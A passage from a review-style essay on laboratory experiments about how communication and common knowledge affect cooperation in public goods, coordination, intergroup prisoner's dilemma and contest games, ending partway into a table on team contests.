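Partner switching in a public goods game would help separate the explanations. Suppose several groups discuss the game and all their members promise to contribute. The experimenter then moves some people to another group, whose remaining members don't know about the move. People who contribute to keep their own word should now give less, because they made no promise to the new group. People who want to avoid disappointing others should give as much as before, since their new groupmates were promised the same contributions and still expect them.

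Recognition requires a different test, such as telling one player after a conversation that the other has already cooperated. That player no longer needs to judge whether the partner is trustworthy, so if people still cooperated more after talking than after silence, recognition could not be the reason.

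## What common knowledge of the payoffs adds

Talk changes what people know as well as what they have promised. Someone who warns a whole group of a danger informs each member and also lets each see that the others have heard. Most experimenters announce the payoffs to everyone, so their results cannot show whether the announcement itself matters. A smaller set of experiments varies whether players know the payoffs, know that the others know them, or know how the others are inclined to behave.

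In theory, knowing what others know can decide the outcome of an assurance game but makes no difference to selfish players in a strict dilemma. The experiments support the claim about assurance games fairly well, but give less support to the one about dilemmas.

### Coordination with one partner

Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, compared levels of knowledge in a game much like the stag hunt. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one version, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, participants played bakers who could make either dinner rolls for a small, certain profit or hot dog buns for a larger profit, but only if a butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would make them only if the price of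 hot dogs was high.

Some bakers had only private knowledge of the price. They learned it from a messenger and did not know whether the butcher had heard it. Others also knew that the butcher had heard it, and some of these knew that the butcher knew that they knew. In the last condition, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone. About 15 percent of people with private knowledge tried to coordinate, compared with about 50 percent of those with second-hand knowledge and 85 percent of those who heard the loudspeaker, according to figures Thomas gave in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). The Association for Psychological Science gives similar figures.

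Thomas calls coordination "a knowledge problem rather than a motivation problem." That is a fair description of this game, since a baker who persuades the butcher to make hot dogs gains nothing by then baking rolls. It does not describe games in which players gain by letting their partners down.

Half of the people with second-hand knowledge still took the risk, although in theory no finite number of layers of knowledge makes it safe. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, explain this theoretical result with two hikers who plan to meet on a mountaintop and share the equipment they need to spend the night there. One sees bad weather coming and texts the other to meet at the base instead. She cannot be sure he received the message, so he confirms it, but then he cannot be sure she received the confirmation. Whoever sent the last message is always in doubt,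 and if only one of them turns back, the other is stranded.

Bolander and colleagues tested 802 people in a coordination game in which a crucial fact could never become common knowledge. Even with few layers of shared knowledge, players acted as if they had common knowledge and were about as certain of their choices, and they lost a lot of money as a result. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), people read about events such as a car crash that two neighbors had seen. When the neighbors saw it in each other's presence, 63 percent of readers thought it justified to attribute to them beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth. When one neighbor had found out without the other's knowledge, 23 percent still thought so. People are therefore more likely to infer common knowledge when an event is public, but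 they sometimes assume it where there is none.

In one experiment, pairs sometimes coordinated better without common knowledge. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013), in *You better play 7*, had pairs of players choose numbers from 1 to 7. If both chose 7, each earned 13 points, and if both chose 1, each earned 7. A player who chose 7 while the partner chose 1 got only 1 point. After some practice rounds, players received the advice to choose 7. The advice helped even when players did not know whether their partner had received it. But under some conditions, pairs coordinated more often when they knew only that both knew of the advice than when the experimenter made it common knowledge by reading it aloud.

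The way players received the advice may explain part of this. Devetag and colleagues displayed it on the screen before every round in the version with the least shared knowledge, but in the version with common knowledge the experimenter read it aloud at the end of the practice phase. Players may simply have seen or heard the advice more often in some versions.

### A threshold that others may not know about

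*Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game* (Deutchman, Amir and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments with 5,580 people in groups of six. Each player had 30 cents and could contribute all of it or nothing. If enough members contributed, the experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among all six. Otherwise the contributors lost their money.

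In the common knowledge condition, players read that everyone had seen the same instructions and knew that the others had too. In the private knowledge condition, they read that only they knew the threshold for certain. The table shows the percentage who contributed, first with private knowledge and then with common knowledge, from *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023).

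| Contributors needed | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 70, 78 | – | – |
| 4 of 6 | 72, 72 | 72, 78 | 77, 82 |
| 6 of 6 | 65, 78 | 76, 81 | 79, 85 |

Averaged over the thresholds, common knowledge raised contributions by 5 to 7 percentage points in each experiment. The increase was far smaller than in the butcher and baker game, but the share of players who contributed was already high without common knowledge. Even a small increase can matter when everyone's contribution is needed. Deutchman and colleagues assigned players to groups at random after the players had chosen, so at the rates in the first experiment, all six members would contribute in about 23 percent of groups with common knowledge and 8 percent of groups without it.

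Even so, when all six players had to contribute, contributing had a lower expected payoff than keeping the money. A contributor got 60 cents if the other five also contributed and nothing otherwise, while a player who kept the money had 30 cents for certain. Contributing pays more on average only if each of the others is at least 87 percent likely to contribute. At the 78 percent reached with common knowledge in the first experiment, a contributor could expect about 17 cents.

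Deutchman and colleagues argue that common knowledge works by reducing uncertainty about what others will do. Players with common knowledge expected about 0.3 more contributors among their five groupmates, and were 9 to 10 points more certain of these predictions on a 100-point scale. Once the researchers accounted for either the predictions or the certainty, the level of knowledge no longer had a significant effect on contributions.

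This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than the effect on contributions. The researchers randomly assigned levels of knowledge but could not assign expectations, and people who want to contribute may assume that others do too. Players with private knowledge also did not know whether the others knew the threshold at all, so learning that they did might have been enough to produce the difference between the conditions, even without common knowledge. Thomas and colleagues' second-hand conditions address that possibility, but Deutchman and colleagues had no such condition.

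The experiments included groups in which nobody knew the threshold and everybody knew this. Of these players, 73 percent contributed in the first experiment and 77 percent in the third, about as many as with private knowledge. Knowing the threshold evidently had little effect on whether players contributed when they could not count on the others to know it too.

### Advice in a strict dilemma

Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra (2006), in *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*, varied the level of knowledge in an ordinary public goods game. Groups of five played for ten rounds, with 10 tokens per round and a marginal per capita return of 0.4, so a player always earned more by keeping the tokens. Afterwards, each player wrote advice to a successor in the next group and received half of what that successor earned.

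The payoffs were public in every version, since the experimenter read the instructions aloud. The versions differed only in how players received the advice. In the private version, each player saw the advice of one predecessor. In the public version, everyone received a sheet with the advice of all the predecessors and knew that the others had the same sheet. In the common-knowledge version, the experimenter also read the sheet aloud.

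| Advice | Contributed on average (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 63.3 | 35.5 |
| Private | 47.8 | 67.8 | 24.1 |
| Public | 37.5 | 64.5 | 9.1 |
| Read aloud | 64.4 | 75.0 | 46.1 |

Groups that heard the advice read aloud contributed the most in every round. Yet their contributions fell by 29 points over the ten rounds, almost exactly as much as those of groups without advice. Hearing the advice together seems to have raised initial contributions without slowing the decline. Players also predicted higher contributions after hearing it, which suggests it made them more optimistic about each other.

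The public sheet's much worse result is harder to explain, because its readers already knew that everyone had the same text, and reading it aloud could add little to that. But players knew who would receive their advice when they wrote it, and those writing for the common-knowledge groups more often urged their successors to contribute a lot, often all 10 tokens. The 27-point gap in these comparisons therefore reflects what the advice said as well as how many people knew that others had heard it.

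The numbers are also uncertain. The average for the public version comes from seven groups at two universities, and each group's advice shaped the next group's play. Chaudhuri and colleagues count only four independent observations.

### Private information and the incentive to exaggerate

In some dilemmas, group members have different information about how much good their contributions will do. Pooling this information would help everyone, but each member gains if the others believe that contributing is worthwhile. *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas* (Cox and Stoddard, 2018) studies this incentive in a game where three players each had one token per round to keep or contribute. The marginal per capita return was equally likely to be 1.1, which made contributing profitable even for a selfish player, or 0, which made it worthless. Each player saw a private signal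 that was right 80 percent of the time, and could then tell the others that the signal was "High" or "Low."

After a single high signal, the expected return is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, so a selfish player keeps the token. After three high signals, the chance that the return is high rises to about 98 percent, and the expected return is 1.08. Honest messages could therefore sometimes make contributing worthwhile for everyone. But a player with a low signal can gain by calling it high. The lie pays off if the signal is wrong, which has a probability of 0.2, and the other two players' signals disagree, which has a probability of 0.32. If they are honest and follow the majority, the lie persuades both to contribute, and the liar gains on average

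0.2 × 0.32 × 2 × 1.1 ≈ 0.14 tokens.

In theory, players should foresee this and ignore the messages. In the experiment, they reported high signals truthfully 98 percent of the time and low signals 89 percent of the time, and 75 of the 96 players never lied. Honesty did not decline over the ten rounds. Most choices matched the majority among the player's own signal and the two messages. This corrected many mistakes, because players could learn from the messages that their own signal was wrong.

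Cox and Stoddard then raised the gain from lying in two versions. In one, the return was either 0.3 or 0.8, so a player always benefited from the others' contributions. In the other, the signals were right only 70 percent of the time. By the same kind of calculation, lying now gained a player about 0.26 or 0.28 tokens, depending on the version. Players with low signals lied significantly more often, and messages improved decisions less. Contributions also declined over time, unlike in the original version.

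Part of this decline may come from suspicion. Players could not see each other's signals, but they could notice when someone reported a high signal and then kept the token. In the original version and the one with the smaller range of returns, players who had seen this were less likely to contribute later, even when most of the information was favorable.

Exaggeration does not always hurt the group. Cox and Stoddard describe an experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues in which only a leader knew whether the return was high, intermediate or low. When the return was intermediate, leaders often said it was high or, if they could be vague, that it was intermediate or high. Truthful messages would have made the group less efficient, because followers might not have contributed.

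In threshold games, players may also fail to use the information in other people's choices. Suppose each player has only a private estimate of how much a public good is worth. A single contribution decides the outcome only when enough others have contributed, and they probably did so because their estimates were high. A player with a low estimate should therefore be more willing to contribute. According to Cox and Stoddard, an earlier experiment by Cox found that players may neglect this inference, so that groups provide the good too rarely.

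Players may also be unsure what it costs the others to contribute. In an experiment by Palfrey and Rosenthal, where each player knew only their own endowment, cheap talk about endowments did not improve efficiency. Open chat has worked better, as in the previously mentioned threshold game with unknown costs.

### Information about other people's inclinations

People can sometimes infer what others intend from whether those others look for information. In *You Know, So I Know!*, Stangenberg and Xu (2025) had pairs contribute to a public good without knowing whether the threshold for providing it was low or high. The pairs reached the threshold 27 percent of the time. This rose to 39 percent when each player could privately buy a signal about the threshold that was right 90 percent of the time, and to 50 percent when players could also see whether their partner had bought one, but not what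 it indicated.

Most of the further improvement came from pairs in which both players bought a signal. These pairs succeeded 69 percent of the time when they could see each other's choice and 54 percent when they could not. But seeing what others do can discourage people as well as reassure them, since players gave less when they saw that their partner had not bought a signal.

The same is true of knowing their motives. Researchers at Aarhus University used tables like those of Fischbacher and Gächter to identify selfish players and conditional cooperators, then paired players of the same type. In some pairs, both players knew each other's type and knew that the other knew too. Each player had 20 points per round and received 0.75 points for every point either player contributed. Each earned 30 points if both contributed everything and 20 if neither contributed. But whatever the other did,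 a player earned more by keeping the points.

In the first ten rounds, selfish players who knew that their partner was selfish contributed slightly less than those who did not know, though the difference was not significant. In an earlier experiment with groups of three, contributions fell more steeply when selfish players knew that the others were selfish too. This makes sense because players with common knowledge that they are all selfish cannot hope to profit from a conditional cooperator.

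The researchers then gave the players new partners and had them tell each other before each round how much they expected the other to contribute. Selfish pairs who knew each other's types now contributed more than selfish pairs who did not, and at times more than the conditional cooperators. In the last round, the selfish pairs who knew each other's types almost completely stopped contributing. The researchers think knowing there was nobody to exploit made mutual cooperation the obvious way to earn money, and that the messages assured each player that the other saw this too. But this condition had only ten players, forming five pairs at a time, so the result needs repeating.

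Players who know that others are cooperative can still fail to coordinate. When an experimenter in Konstanz made players' conditional preferences common knowledge before a one-shot game, some groups had several equilibria, and their members did not agree on how to choose among them. The effect of information about the payoffs can also depend on the group. Stangenberg and Xu cite an experiment by Aksoy and Krasteva in which learning the return from a public good raised contributions in less generous groups but lowered them in more generous ones.

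### How much depends on the game

The advice experiment gives some reason to think that common knowledge has an effect in a strict dilemma, and so does the result at the lowest threshold that Deutchman and colleagues used. When two of six players had to contribute, someone whose contribution completed the pair gave up 30 cents and got back 20. If more than one other player contributed, keeping the money paid even better. Free riding was therefore dominant despite the threshold, yet common knowledge raised contributions from 70 to 78 percent.

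Neither result is conclusive. The advice experiment changed both what players heard and who knew about it. Only one experiment used the threshold of two, and its players may have assumed that reaching any threshold was worth the cost. Still, conditional cooperation could explain both results, since conditional cooperators need reassurance that others will cooperate, even when free riding would pay more.

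The effect may last longer when cooperating is also in each player's interest. In *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game*, Cronk, Aktipis and colleagues describe another experiment by Chaudhuri and his colleagues, which used a larger version of the stag hunt. Without common knowledge of how best to play, coordination soon broke down. When the experimenter read advice aloud, players coordinated at high rates and kept doing so, but in the public goods game contributions declined even after everyone had heard the advice. The comparison suggests that common knowledge can sustain cooperation when players have no reason to defect, but only raises its starting level when they do. However, the two experiments differed in more than their payoffs.

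A better test would try each level of knowledge in each type of game. None of the experiments described here does this fully. Deutchman and colleagues also ran a game without a threshold, but did not vary the level of knowledge in it.

A test could use the four-player game described earlier, with half the groups playing the ordinary version and half playing the threshold version with the 15-token loss. Within each version, some players would learn the payoffs privately, some would also learn that the others knew them, and some would hear them announced to the whole group. Selfish players should respond to the announcement only in the version with the loss. If contributions rose equally in both versions, reassurance among conditional cooperators would be the likelier explanation. Players could fill in Fischbacher and Gächter's tables beforehand to show whether the conditional cooperators were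 the ones who responded.

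## Talk within and between competing groups

In most of the games described so far, a contribution helps every player. But people also make sacrifices to help their group defeat another. Soldiers who fight bravely help their own army and harm the enemy's, and workers who go on strike help their colleagues at their employer's expense. If talk makes people more willing to sacrifice for their group, it could make conflict between groups worse.

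The Israeli psychologist Gary Bornstein studied competition between groups from the 1980s on. In *Intergroup Conflict* (2002), he reviews experiments in which the best choice for an individual can differ from the best choice for their group, and both can differ from what is best for all the groups together.

### A dilemma inside each team and between the teams

The intergroup prisoner's dilemma is a game between two teams in which contributing costs the member, helps the team and harms the other team. Goren and Bornstein (2000), in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, define it by three properties:

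- A player always earns more by withholding a contribution, whatever everyone else does.
- The members of a team each earn more if all of them contribute than if none of them does, whatever the other team does.
- All players in both teams earn more if nobody contributes than if everybody does.

The first two properties create a social dilemma inside each team. The last two create a prisoner's dilemma between the teams.

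Suppose two teams of three play the game. Each player starts with 2 points and either keeps both or contributes both. Every player then receives a bonus of

3 + contributors in own team − contributors in the other team.

A player who contributes gives up 2 points and raises their own bonus by only 1. But each of their two teammates also gets 1 point, so the team's bonuses rise by 3 points in total. Those 3 points come from the other team, whose members each lose 1. The table shows what each member of a team earns when all its members make the same choice.

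| | Other team withholds | Other team contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Own team withholds | 5 | 2 |
| Own team contributes | 6 | 3 |

A team does better by contributing, whatever its rivals do. But if both teams contribute in full, the bonuses are the same as if nobody had contributed, and each of the six players is 2 points worse off. In Goren and Bornstein's game, each player also earned 5 points a round when nobody contributed and 3 when everybody did.

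A player's choice to keep the points does not show whether the player is free riding on teammates or trying to make peace with the other side. In earlier experiments by Bornstein and his colleagues, people played the game repeatedly without talking, and contributions slowly fell towards zero. Goren and Bornstein attribute this to selfish learning, because computer simulations of players who repeat whatever has paid well closely reproduced the decline. Such learning makes everyone in this game richer, although it makes everyone poorer in a public goods game.

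### Talk inside each team

Bornstein's first experiments with talk used games that people played only once. Goren and Bornstein report that discussion among teammates greatly increased contributions in several kinds of team game, including the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. In *Solving Public Good Problems in Competition Between Equal and Unequal Size Groups*, Rapoport and Bornstein (1989) concluded that discussion in effect turns the conflict into a two-player game. Each team picks the number of contributors that protects it best against the worst its rivals could do, even if another number would earn it more.

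A later experiment with a prize for the winning team supports the idea that talk lets a team act as one player. In Zhang's (2016) *Communication in Asymmetric Group Competition over Public Goods*, teams of five beat teams of three about half the time when teammates could not communicate, but 88 percent of the time when they could chat.

Goren and Bornstein wanted to know whether teammates who could talk to each other would use the talk to fight the other team or to make peace. They had 120 students in Jerusalem play in sessions of six, with two teams of three in separate rooms. Each session lasted 60 rounds, but the players did not know this in advance. In ten sessions, teammates could talk to each other, but not to the other team, for six minutes before the first round and for one or two minutes before each later round. In the other ten, nobody could talk.

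Players contributed 63 percent of the time when they could talk to their teammates and 25 percent of the time when they could not. Talk largely solved the free-rider problem inside the teams, a great success by the standard of the earlier public goods experiments, but it also reduced the players' earnings. With the payoffs in the example, players who could talk would average about 3.7 points a round, compared with 4.5 for those who could not.

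The sessions with talk varied widely around the average. The table shows how they ended. Its last column gives the players' earnings in the last 30 rounds on a scale from 0 (everybody always contributes) to 100 (nobody ever contributes).

| Outcome | Sessions | Earnings in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 4 | 85 to 100 |
| Partial conflict | 3 | 26 to 32 |
| Near-total conflict | 3 | 0 to 11 |

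Early on, talk mostly led teams to contribute. Later, it either ended contributions abruptly or helped keep them high. Without talk, contributions declined gradually, and some players kept contributing throughout. So only teams that could talk ended up in either a complete and stable peace or a lasting all-out conflict.

### How some teams made peace

In the peaceful sessions, teams treated any contribution by the other side as an attack. Only 4 percent of players contributed after a round in which no rival had, but 86 percent did after a round in which at least one rival had. In the remaining sessions, more than 80 percent of players contributed even after a round in which no rival had.

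The teams could not talk to each other, so they had to signal through their choices. The signal that worked was a drop from three contributors to none in a single round, often repeated in the next. Smaller drops usually got no response. In one session, a team went from three contributors to one and the other followed, but this partial truce eventually broke down and the game ended in full conflict.

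Goren and Bornstein suggest a reason why it fails to bring peace when only some members of a team stop contributing. If one or two members stop, their rivals cannot tell whether the team is offering peace or is divided. If it is divided, the rivals do best to press their advantage, because a divided team cannot retaliate. Only a team that can clearly get all its members to contribute gives its rivals a selfish reason to hold back. This would explain why players in the peaceful sessions never expressed mistrust of their own teammates, while some players in the other sessions did.

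Recordings of the discussions also show that teams in the peaceful sessions talked about beating their rivals about as often as teams in the other sessions, so peace did not require friendly feelings. But in every peaceful session with complete recordings, both teams explicitly discussed the fact that everyone would gain if nobody contributed. Both teams did so in only one of the six other sessions.

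These comparisons rest on ten sessions, and the researchers did not decide which teams would discuss peace, so some teams may have discussed it because their rivals had already shown restraint. But the coders counted statements from the first 30 rounds, while sessions were classified by the last 30, so the conversations were not simply comments on how the game had ended.

### Fear and greed

A team in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma has two reasons to compete. Its members may fear earning 2 points instead of 3 if their rivals compete and they do not. They may also be greedy for 6 points instead of 5 if their rivals do not compete. Bornstein and his colleagues separated these motives by changing the payoffs.

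In an assurance game between teams, a team's only reason to compete is fear, because attacking peaceful rivals earns it less than leaving them in peace, whereas in a game of chicken its only reason is greed. In *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir (1996) propose chicken as a model of military and industrial confrontations in which both sides make threats and both face disaster if neither yields. The illustrative numbers below show what each member of a team earns.

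| Game | Both teams hold back | Only own team competes | Only the other team competes | Both teams compete | Reason to compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | Fear and greed |
| Assurance game | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Fear |
| Chicken | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | Greed |

Bornstein, Mingelgrin and Rutte (1996) first tested the assurance game and chicken with communication allowed only within teams. In *The Effects of Within-Group Communication on Group Decision and Individual Choice*, they report that the vast majority of teams chose to compete in both games, and that almost all members followed their team's decision. The teams gave different reasons for competing in the two games.

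In *Between-Group Communication and Conflict Resolution in Assurance and Chicken Games*, Bornstein and Gilula (2003) had two teams of three hold separate discussions, then talk to each other, and finally talk among themselves again before each player decided individually. No players contributed to the conflict in the assurance game, but 78 percent did in the chicken game. Bornstein and Gilula conclude that communication between groups is highly effective when fear drives the conflict and useless when greed does.

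This is close to what Farrell and Rabin's theory predicts. In the assurance game, a promise to hold back is self-committing, because a team wants to keep the promise once its rivals believe it. Aumann's objection to such promises applies to the payoffs in the table, but the teams in the experiment still made peace.

In the game of chicken, a team that is sure its rivals will hold back earns more by competing. Two teams that promise each other restraint therefore both have a reason to break their word, and a team that promises restraint on its own invites its rivals to compete. A team does better to threaten to compete. If its rivals believe the threat, they do best to hold back, and the team then gains by carrying it out. Both teams thus have a reason to insist that they will compete, which may be why the meetings helped so little.

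The contrast with the 1996 experiment suggests that meeting the other side ended the conflict in the assurance game. Talk inside the teams had not been enough, even though every team would have preferred peace, presumably because the teams had no good way to learn that their rivals preferred it too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a meeting can calm teams' fears, but they still gain by attacking peaceful rivals.

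### Helping teammates without harming rivals

Contributing in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma both helps a player's own team and hurts the other team, and the player may want either effect or both. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation*, let players help their team without hurting the other. Players could put money into either of two pools. Both pools cost the contributor money and helped their team, but only one also harmed the other team. With the numbers from the earlier example, a player could pay 2 points to give each teammate and themselves 1 point, and choose whether this would also take 1 point from each rival.

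Players contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool. When teammates could talk beforehand, they contributed more to that pool but no more to the harmful one. This changes the interpretation of the 63 percent in Goren and Bornstein's experiment, where discussion probably made teammates more loyal to each other, but the game gave them no way to act on that loyalty without harming the other group.

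The result is less reassuring for conflicts in which one side can gain only if the other loses. For instance, *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* reports that when teams competed for a prize, talk within teams lowered payoffs, while talk between teams raised them. Laboratory teams also usually have no past injuries to avenge.

Some groups do care about coming out ahead of their rivals. Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, found that groups sometimes competed for higher standing even in games where both sides' interests coincided. But they held back somewhat when competing would have reduced their own earnings. Halevy and colleagues' players had no such financial reason to avoid the harmful pool, since it also helped their own team, yet they hardly used it.

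### Why groups compete more than individuals

Another line of research compares groups with individuals in the same game. The American psychologists Chester Insko and John Schopler began this work in the 1980s. In many of their experiments, two people or two groups sat in separate rooms and studied the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The individuals, or representatives of the groups, then met in a central room to discuss what to do, and returned to their own rooms to decide.

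Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons in *Beyond the Group Mind* and found that groups generally competed more than individuals in games where the two sides' interests partly conflict. Psychologists call this difference the discontinuity effect. It was larger when the conflict of interest was severe and when group members made a joint decision instead of deciding individually. Insko and colleagues reported the same difference for the intergroup prisoner's dilemma in *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*.

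The difference between groups and individuals was also larger when participants could communicate freely. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Role of Communication in Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1993) let players withdraw instead of cooperating or competing. Talking to the opponent increased cooperation more among individuals than among groups. Without talk, individuals withdrew more than groups did. This suggests that the gap grows with talk at least partly because individuals benefit more from it, and not necessarily because talk makes groups more aggressive.

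Insko and colleagues had predicted both results from fear and greed. People tend to distrust groups more than individuals, so they are less likely to believe a group's promises. Group members can also encourage each other to take advantage of the other side, whereas a person acting alone has nobody to approve of a selfish choice.

Pressure from one's own side is a third possible reason. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, tested it with 236 female students in Southampton, who each played one prisoner's dilemma after a one-minute video conversation with their opponent. Some played as individuals, while others believed they belonged to a group of three that would share its earnings. Half the participants expected to meet the two people on their side of the room afterwards to discuss their decisions,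 and the other half expected their choices to stay anonymous.

| | Competed when choices were private | Competed when they expected to discuss their choices |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 17% | 14% |
| Group members | 26% | 50% |

Group members competed significantly more than individuals only when they expected to answer to their group. About half of the group members thought that their teammates wanted them to compete, whether or not their choices were private. They were evidently more likely to act on this belief when their teammates would find out. None of them had discussed the game with their teammates, so they were guessing what the others wanted. They may have guessed wrong, since most group members who chose in private cooperated.

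The same pressure affects leaders who decide for a group. In *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, Pinter, Insko and colleagues (2007) found that leaders who had to answer to their group competed more than individuals did. Leaders who were prone to guilt and did not have to answer to anyone cooperated about as much as individuals. A representative may therefore find it hard to keep a promise to the other side that a private person would have kept. But if members let their leader know that they want peace, the same pressure could make the leader more cooperative.

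### When groups become more cooperative

Groups may compete less if they expect to meet again. In an experiment described in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity reduction through the anticipation of future interaction* (Insko, Schopler and colleagues, 2001), this expectation reduced competition between groups but not between individuals. This happened only in groups whose members scored high on a measure of abstract thinking and trusted their opponents.

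Experience can even reverse the usual tendency of groups to compete more than individuals. Cooper and Kagel (2022), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in IRPD Games*, had teams and individuals play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation was rare at first, and teams cooperated somewhat less than individuals. But cooperation rose faster among teams, and they ended up cooperating significantly more. Once a team had adopted a cooperative strategy, it rarely abandoned it. The peaceful teams in Jerusalem were similarly stable. Many of the experiments that found groups to be more competitive lasted ten rounds or fewer, which may have been too short for groups to discover that cooperation is profitable.

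Groups can also learn to cooperate before they face the dilemma. Cason, Lau and Mui (2019), in *Prior interaction, identity, and cooperation in the Inter-group Prisoner's Dilemma*, had members of two groups play a coordination game with each other before a single round of the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. The rate of cooperation, meaning restraint towards the other group, was 42 percent, compared with 8 percent without the earlier game. A survey and the players' chat messages suggested that people who had succeeded together cared more about the other group's members.

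Modest concern for the other team could be enough to change a team's decision. In the example with teams of three, when a team attacks a peaceful one, each attacker gains 1 point and each victim loses 3. Players who value a rival's point at more than a third of their own would rather leave a peaceful team alone. If they care this much only about rivals who also hold back, the dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which the teams have to convince each other of their good intentions.

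Talk between the groups seems to help with that. An earlier paper from the same project, *Identity, Bounded Rationality, and Coordination in the Inter-Group Prisoner's Dilemma*, reports that the coordination game raised cooperation by 400 percent from its initial 8.3 percent. When the groups could also communicate with each other, the increase was 700 percent, which implies a cooperation rate of about two thirds. Bornstein and Gilula's teams talked to each other without any earlier shared success, and most of their members still chose to compete in the game of chicken. Shared success may make talk more useful by weakening greed, but testing this would require groups that talk without first playing the coordination game, and the same payoffs in every condition.

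## Talk and overspending in contests and patent races

In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses only whether to join the conflict. Lobbyists, armies and firms racing for a patent must also decide how much to spend on winning. Economists study this decision with contests, games in which rivals spend resources they can't recover to raise their chance of winning a prize. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee point out in *Experimental Research on Contests* (2024) that outsiders can often see who won a war or a patent race but not how much effort each side made, so economists often use laboratory experiments.

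Rivals in a contest would all be richer if they agreed to spend less. Talk can help them reach such an agreement, but it can also help each side compete harder.

### The Tullock contest

The most popular version takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock. Each rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, as if every dollar bought one ticket in a lottery. A player who spends x on a prize worth v, against a rival who spends y, can expect to earn

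v × x ÷ (x + y) − x.

Each extra dollar raises the player's chance of winning by less than the one before. The most profitable reply to a rival who spends y is to spend √(v × y) − y, where v is the value of the prize. In the Nash equilibrium, each rival spends v/4, which is the most profitable reply to the other's v/4. For a prize of 60, each spends 15, so together they spend half the value of the prize. Each wins half the time and earns 15 on average. If neither spent anything, a coin toss would decide the winner, so each would still win half the time but would earn 30 on average.

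Players are tempted to break an agreement to spend nothing, because a player who spends 1 against a rival who spends nothing is certain to win and earns 59. But the best amount to spend depends on what the rival spends. It is about 14 if the rival spends 8, and zero if the rival spends 60.

The lottery also gives the smaller spender a chance of winning. In contests where the bigger spender always wins, people spend more, as theory predicts.

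### Why people overspend

Contestants usually spend even more than the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, reports that median overspending was 72 percent across 30 experiments on contests between individuals. With a prize of 60, two rivals would each spend about 26 instead of 15, leaving each with an average profit of 4. If both spent 30, they would use up the whole prize. In some experiments, participants lost money on average.

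Some people enjoy winning for its own sake. *Let's (Not) Escalate This! Leadership and Communication in a Group Contest* (Heine and Riedl, 2025) cites an experiment in which more than 40 percent of participants spent money trying to win a prize of $0. A player who values the prize at v and the pleasure of winning at w should spend (v + w)/4. For this pleasure alone to explain the median overspending, w would have to be about 43 when the prize is 60, which seems a lot for an anonymous game.

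Other players may want to earn more than their rival. If each player dislikes a dollar going to the rival k times as much as they like a dollar of their own, both spend (1 + k) × v/4. A k of 0.72 would produce the median overspending. Players who cared only about the difference between the two incomes would have a k of 1 and each spend 30, half the value of the prize.

Mistakes probably contribute too. Luck decides each round, so a player who spends 40 and wins makes a profit of 20 and may not notice that 40 was too much. Chowdhury and colleagues list impulsiveness and slow learning from such noisy results among the explanations. They report that overspending typically shrinks when people repeat a simple contest, which suggests that some of it comes from inexperience. It does not shrink in some contests with several stages. Pairs of players don't necessarily overspend when the bigger spender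 always wins.

Spending between groups can reach five times the equilibrium level, but that comparison is partly misleading because the equilibrium is calculated for members who care only about their own prizes. In Heine and Riedl's experiment, two teams of four competed, and each member of the winning team received 480 tokens. A team's chance of winning depended on its total spending. In equilibrium, selfish members spend a total of 480/4, or 120 tokens, per team. If each team acted like a single person, it would count all four members' prizes and spend 480, four times as much. The teams spent almost three times the equilibrium amount. Some of what economists call overspending between groups is therefore loyalty to teammates. If talk makes teams more united, it should increase their spending.

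### Talk inside competing teams

Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2015) tested this in *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, extending an experiment they had first reported in *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games*. Teams of three students at Purdue University faced the same opposing team for 30 rounds. In each round, every player received 60 laboratory francs, worth $2, and decided how many to spend on the contest. Each member of the winning team then received another 60 francs.

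Only the lowest contribution in a team counted towards its chance of winning. Some research projects similarly fail if any member does their part badly. Excluding their starting money, players would earn an average of 30 francs if all six spent nothing, 22 if all spent 8, and 15 if all spent 15.

If teammates cannot talk, any common contribution from 0 to 15 is an equilibrium. A player who raises their contribution alone wastes the money, because the team's lowest contribution stays the same. But if three teammates all move from 0 to 1 while the other team stays at 0, they are certain to win and earn 59 each. Once both teams can coordinate such moves, the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute 15, the worst of the original equilibria.

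Members of some teams could chat with each other for 60 seconds before each round. Eight pairs of teams played each version.

| Who could chat with teammates | Team's lowest contribution | Average contribution | Average earnings from the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 8.3 | 11.2 | 18.8 |
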